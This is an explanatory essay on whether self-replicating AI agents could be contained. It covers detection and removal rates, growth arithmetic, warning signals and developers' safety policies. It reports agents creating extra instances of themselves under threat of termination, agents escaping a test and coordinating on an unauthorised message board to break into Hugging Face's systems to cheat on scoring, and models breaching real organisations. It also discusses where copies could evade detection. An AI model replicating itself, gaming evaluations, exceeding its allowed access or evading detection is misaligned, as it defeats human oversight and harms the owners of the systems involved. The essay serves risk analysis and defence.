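METR's conclusion depends on the agents being good at hiding. In its early 2026 evaluations, METR found them weak at this, though it expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months.

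A population that lives by fraud also becomes harder to hide as it grows, because more victims complain. The FBI received about 21,000 reports of business email compromise in 2024, so agents with the 5% share of that market that METR assumes would produce about 1,100 complaints a year to the FBI alone. Investigators can trace those complaints to bank accounts more easily than to servers, but a population that has to keep replacing its accounts will grow more slowly.

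Several other replies concern the machines and the money:

- **Chips.** A small number of companies own most of the world's data-centre chips, so a few of them could remove many copies. This doesn't cover gaming chips in private hands, which METR included in its scenario.
- **Transfers.** Copying weights would stand out on a monitored company network, as experts told Live Science, but much less in an AI data centre.
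- **Power.** A server with eight H100s draws up to about ten kilowatts, so 2,600 of them would need roughly 26 megawatts. That would be conspicuous at one private site, but hardly noticeable if they were a small part of the load at many commercial data centres.
- **Payments.** Freezing a population's money stops it from starting new copies, and existing ones shut down as their prepaid rent runs out. It does nothing to copies on stolen machines.

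Defenders would also have AI, and far more computing power to run it on. The extra computing power would speed up detection much more than it would speed up the legal process. A defensive agent that finds a copy on somebody else's server still needs the owner or a court to act, and the copy could move without anyone's permission in the meantime.

### Where the copies run

The replies to METR are strongest for rented servers, because the host can switch off any server it owns and defenders in the invented example need to remove only about 4% of copies a day. The host's main difficulty is telling copies apart from legitimate customers. Suppose a company rents out 100,000 servers, 100 of which hold copies, and its detector catches 90% of the copies but wrongly flags 1% of the other servers. It would flag 90 servers that hold copies and about 1,000 that don't. The company would need staff to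 review these cases, a quick way for customers to appeal, and a way to warn other hosts about confirmed copies. Cloud identity rules could make the review easier, but only if companies enforce them. METR's argument fits better where agents obtain their own hardware through human helpers, because no cloud company can turn that hardware off.

Shutdown alone would fail if copies on stolen servers spread nearly as fast as in Palisade's fastest case. To stop a population that doubled every 54 minutes, defenders would have to find the average copy within about 80 minutes. Even if the population doubled only about every 30 hours, the Toronto worm's pace, they would have less than two days. Organisations typically take longer than that to notice an intrusion.

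The supply of vulnerable servers would matter much more than the speed of removal. Suppose each attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds on a third of suitable targets. If one in 20 of the servers a copy tries is suitable, the population doubles about every 38 hours, and defenders must remove 44% of it a day to keep pace. If only one in 200 is suitable, doubling takes about 16 days and removing 4% a day is enough. Programmes that get owners to fix known weaknesses promptly could therefore let defenders keep pace without finding copies any faster.

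Stolen servers would also be easier to recover after the first wave than household devices. They are expensive, and most belong to organisations with technical staff and a strong reason to want them back. The number of copies could grow very large in a few days and then shrink quickly if owners fixed the weakness before reconnecting their machines.

Household devices best fit METR's picture of a scattered population. Their owners rarely notice an infection, and no company can switch them all off. Internet providers can still control access to the internet for many of these devices, because more than 87% of Mirai infections were in home broadband networks. Noroozian adds in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many of the infected devices are the providers' own routers, which gives providers a reason to help.

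Quarantine works but is costly, as Noroozian notes. About half the quarantined customers in the Mirai study contacted the help desk, and a few threatened to leave. At that rate, cleaning up a botnet the size of Kimwolf could lead to around a million calls. Çetin and colleagues found that few providers had quarantine systems and suggested that governments might have to make providers legally responsible for dealing with infections.

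Whether household clean-ups could keep pace depends mainly on the model's skill. If copies of Qwen3.5-9B took as long to set up as Anthropic's figures for its TV boxes suggest, and one attempt in three succeeded, households would have to remove 14% to 25% of copies a day, which is close to what quarantine achieved. If every attempt succeeded, they would have to remove 33% to 58% a day, a rate no group in the Mirai study approached.

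Larger models are vulnerable on such devices because each copy is spread across many of them, so even a low removal rate per device can be very damaging. Gemma4-26B-A4B needed 15 boxes, and a copy without spares stops when it loses any one of them. If people clean each box at a rate of 10% a day, a copy loses one about every 16 hours, while setting up a successor takes at least 71 hours. The copy would have to keep replacing lost boxes just to survive. Even at 1% a day, it would lose one about every week.

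### Ineradicable or merely large?

Defenders who can keep the number of copies down may still struggle to remove the last one. If they shrink a population of 10,000 copies by 10% a day, it takes about three months to reach one copy, and they may never know that they have found the last. If a surviving file or a person then starts one new copy a week, and the population still shrinks by 10% a day between restarts, between one and two copies will be running on average. Defenders could not eradicate this population, but it would be too small to do much unless the copies were very capable.

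Old worms often end up in this state. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, and its makers later abandoned it. Six years after defenders took over the addresses it used for instructions, nearly a million machines still carried it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten studied the clean-up and found no clear effect from national campaigns against botnets, according to Çetin and colleagues. The failure to remove Conficker did little harm because it could no longer receive orders. An AI copy would be different because it could keep acting without orders.

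Mirai persisted more actively, with others building new versions after its source code became public. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a study of more than four years of infection data, still counted it among the dominant families of malware for connected devices. An open-weight replicator might persist in the same way, with people repeatedly clearing infections while new versions appeared.

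A large population can also be easy to reduce. If ten thousand agents all rent their model from one company, they may stop running as soon as the company identifies and closes their accounts. Hundreds of copies spread across household devices in fifty countries could survive for years, although they could do much less work.

People could therefore lose control of the number of copies on one kind of machine but not on another. The loss could last a week, until owners fixed a common weakness, or be permanent in countries where no provider would pay for a clean-up. Anthropic's study recommends making replication harder while preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

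## How much warning would there be?

If a single copy escaped and the number of copies doubled every 18 days, there would be 10,000 after about eight months. If the number doubled every 53 minutes, there would be 10,000 after about 12 hours. In practice people would have less time to respond, because nobody is likely to notice the first copy. Some warning could come before any escape, from tests and from how models behave while their developers still control them, and much of it already has.

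### Which signals have already appeared?

Ideally the signs of danger would come in the order below, with time to prepare between them.

| Signal | Seen by late November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Models have most of the separate skills | Yes |
| A model completes the whole cycle in a test | Yes, on weak servers with no defenders |
| A model tries to copy itself unprompted | Partly: agents have started more instances than a task needed, and have broken into real systems for other reasons |
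| A copy runs outside anyone's control | No public report of one |
| The number of such copies grows measurably | No |

Experts disagree about how soon the remaining signals might appear. Anthropic forecast in October that small models could replicate by the end of 2026. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, says he would have expected to start worrying in about the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models, but considers it an open question whether they will have the consequences Anthropic describes. Jessica Ji gives no date, but calls the likelihood of models spreading by themselves "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

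No one has reported a copy at large, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. In November, Google described a criminal system that used several AI models to find and exploit software flaws without supervision. Investigators learned of it from a server its operator had left unsecured, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The article doesn't mention self-copying, but a self-copying agent might look much the same from outside. Criminals also steal access to commercial models, sometimes running up bills of more than $100,000 a day for the account's owner. An agent that ran on stolen accounts would be hard to tell apart from these thieves.

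### Would a model copy itself unprompted?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would make too many copies of themselves without being told to make any. The study, from September 2025 and revised in April 2026, covers 21 model variants from 2024 and 2025. Each agent helped run an online service on a cluster (a group of machines managed by the same software) and had permission to start more instances of itself there.

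In one test, the agent had to restore an overloaded service, for which three instances were enough. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances to free resources. The best response was to set up a separate installation that the process would not touch. Each model took each test ten times. The table shows the percentage of trials in which selected models created more instances than they needed.

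| Model | Overload | Threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 80 | 40 |
| o4-mini | 60 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 90 |

Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, but this depends on what counts as pronounced. Of the 21 variants, 14 created too many instances at least once under overload, and 11 did under threat of termination. Only seven did so in at least half of their overload trials, and only eight in at least half of their termination trials.

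The results are weak evidence that models have a goal of spreading, because adding instances was a sensible way to do the assigned job and the agents had permission to use the machines. Some of the extra instances seem to have resulted from confusion. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully set up a separate installation, then took the old one's continuing decline as a sign of failure and set up another. For closed models, a new instance contained only the harness and its settings, while the weights stayed with the provider.

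The models' behaviour changed considerably between the two tests. The Claude models never exceeded the limit under overload but usually did under threat of termination, while Qwen2.5-72B did the opposite. A developer that tested only one situation could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Each result comes from only ten trials, though, so a model that never exceeded the limit in a test could still do so up to about 30% of the time.

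Zhang and colleagues also repeated the overload test with an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding instances, and o4-mini added them in two trials instead of nine. The researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding instances in all ten trials. When they also told the agents that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini added instances in three trials instead of two. They interpret this as a sign that self-preservation can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial is far too small to show that.

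*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also includes the termination result, but it reports the same experiment and so doesn't independently confirm it. The instructions and figures are the same, and the two papers share several authors. The report examines newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for other dangers, but its replication results cover only the older ones.

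### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the repository for AI models. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

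The agents were trying to cheat on the test. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

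OpenAI had started the agents itself, and its account describes no agent copying its weights to another machine, so this was not autonomous replication. But the incident shows that agents may take over other people's computers without wanting to survive or multiply. An agent that persistent might also copy itself if more copies would help it finish a task, so people looking for signs of self-preservation could miss the warning.

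The agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but much less so about an escaped copy, which could run without that harness or those instructions. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, so instances of the same model can behave differently in the same situation.

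Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The company said Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of them, according to the news site Common Dreams. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. This is Anthropic's own account, but the explanation is plausible and makes these cases weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models are inclined to escape.

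That spring, METR had already concluded that AI agents could start small unauthorized deployments inside the companies that built them (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first signs and more than a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

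OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

### Why the signals might come out of order

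A person could deliberately release a self-copying agent. Tests of a model's propensity to escape would give no warning of this, because no model would have tried to escape. The person could also supply whatever the model couldn't obtain itself, such as an account or a list of vulnerable machines, so the release might come before any model could complete the whole replication cycle alone.

Tests can also come too late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before outsiders can examine it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Researchers might therefore see a model try to replicate unprompted before anyone has published a test in which the same model completes every step of replication.

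The first copy to escape may also go unnoticed until it has many descendants, in which case the first public sign would be the population's growth. A population could also shrink at first and grow later. Suppose a few hundred copies on household devices were slowly dying out because their model made too many mistakes. If a better open-weight model came out and the copies managed to install it, their numbers could start rising without another escape.

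### From growth to time

A population that grows from n copies to N and doubles every D days takes

D × log₂(N/n)

days to do so. Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings. The table shows how much of that time is left when people first notice the population, assuming that they have not removed any copies.

| Copies when noticed | Doubling every 18 days | Every 3 days | Every 53 minutes |
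|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 40 days | 12 hours |
| 10 | 6 months | 30 days | 9 hours |
| 100 | 4 months | 20 days | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 months | 10 days | 3 hours |

These figures depend on assumed conditions and are not forecasts. The 18-day figure comes from the invented example of rented servers, and the 53-minute figure comes from Palisade's simulation with unlimited weak targets. Three days is within the range estimated for small models on television boxes if every attempt succeeds.

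If the population is first detected at 100 copies instead of one, half of the time to respond is already gone, whatever the growth rate. Late detection is less serious when growth is slow, because more time remains. Companies and governments can organise a joint response in four months but not in six hours.

Defenders may also have to act well before there are 10,000 copies. Suppose the team in the earlier example, which can remove 100 copies a day, first noticed the population when it reached 100 copies. If the population doubled every 18 days, the team would have 85 days before it fell behind, but with a doubling time of three days it would have only six days. If the population doubled every 53 minutes, the team would already be too late, because it could keep pace with only about five copies.

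Measuring growth also takes time. If monitoring covered only a tenth of the copies, roughly as in the Mirai clean-up, defenders would typically see their first copy when there were about ten. They would then need further counts to tell growth from chance. If they saw 10 copies one week and 20 the next, the population might have doubled, but even in a steady population a change that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten.

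Responding quickly could matter more than detecting the problem quickly. OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first signs to an investigation. In that time, a population that doubled every 18 days would grow about eightfold, while one that doubled every three days would in theory grow more than 200,000-fold. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Even a population that doubled every 53 minutes would grow by only about half in that time. But OpenAI can make such a rule only for machines it controls, and nobody has a comparable arrangement for copies spread across many companies and countries.

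### The delay before open-weight models catch up

Tests of closed models can give an earlier warning, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to gain the same abilities later. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were roughly four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model passed a test of a dangerous ability today, and somebody released a self-copying agent as soon as an open-weight model could pass it too. At the 18-day pace, 10,000 copies would exist about a year from now. At the three-day pace it would take a little over five months, and at the 53-minute pace about four months.

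Much of the time it takes open-weight models to catch up can pass before the public learns what a new model can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Palisade published the model's 81% success rate in May. If open-weight models were four months behind, only about one month of warning remained.

The four-month figure is uncertain, and it describes general ability, not replication. AISI's earlier range was four to eight months. Counting from February, an open-weight model should have matched Opus 4.6 between June and October 2026, but matching it on general benchmarks would not guarantee an 81% success rate at copying itself. A model small enough to run on household devices would probably take longer. If someone stole a closed model's weights, there would be no delay.

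A small open-weight model has already copied itself from one poorly secured server with suitable chips to another. The delay between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones therefore no longer provides warning of that kind of replication. It is still useful for abilities that no model has shown, such as surviving against competent defenders.

### What developers promised to do

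A warning is much more useful if somebody has agreed in advance how to respond. AI companies' safety policies were supposed to set out that response by defining ability thresholds at which a company would strengthen its safeguards. Replication has become less important in those policies even as models have become better at it.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, made the ability to replicate a reason to require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous work in general, based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached it would need further testing, and Anthropic would speed up its work on safeguards but would not automatically have to apply stronger ones. Anthropic saw the checkpoint as a step towards several dangerous abilities, including replication. Version 3.0 of the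 policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the checkpoint from its autonomy thresholds.

There was a reasonable case for dropping that test. By early 2026, leading agents were completing some software projects that take people days or weeks, so Anthropic would have learned little about the differences between new models from a checkpoint at two to eight hours. That justifies using a harder test, but it doesn't justify having no threshold for replication.

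OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked autonomy, including self-replication, as one of its main risks. The April 2025 version moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories. OpenAI reserves its formal thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It said the research categories did not yet meet those criteria and needed better threat models and tests.

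The objection that replication is hard to measure was fair in early 2025, when evaluators mostly had separate tests of individual skills. It is weaker now that Palisade has published an end-to-end test with eight scored milestones. Replication also seems a strong candidate for a harm that cannot be remedied, since nobody can recall copies running on other people's machines.

METR, whose founders did much to establish replication as a safety concern, gave a dedicated replication threshold lower priority than general autonomy. The argument is that an agent able to survive on its own would need to be good at long, varied tasks, so a general measure should give warning first. A very autonomous model could also do serious damage inside its developer's systems without copying itself.

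That argument works better for the strongest closed models than for small open-weight ones. A small model with unimpressive scores on general tests might still replicate well, so a general threshold set at the level of dangerous frontier models could miss it. Anthropic warned about this kind of model in its October study, eight months after its revised policy took effect.

A replication threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would do little about models that other companies release. It would be most useful at companies that publish weights. Before each release, such a company would have to test whether the model can replicate, using the best harness it could build and after fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, since users can do both once they have the weights.
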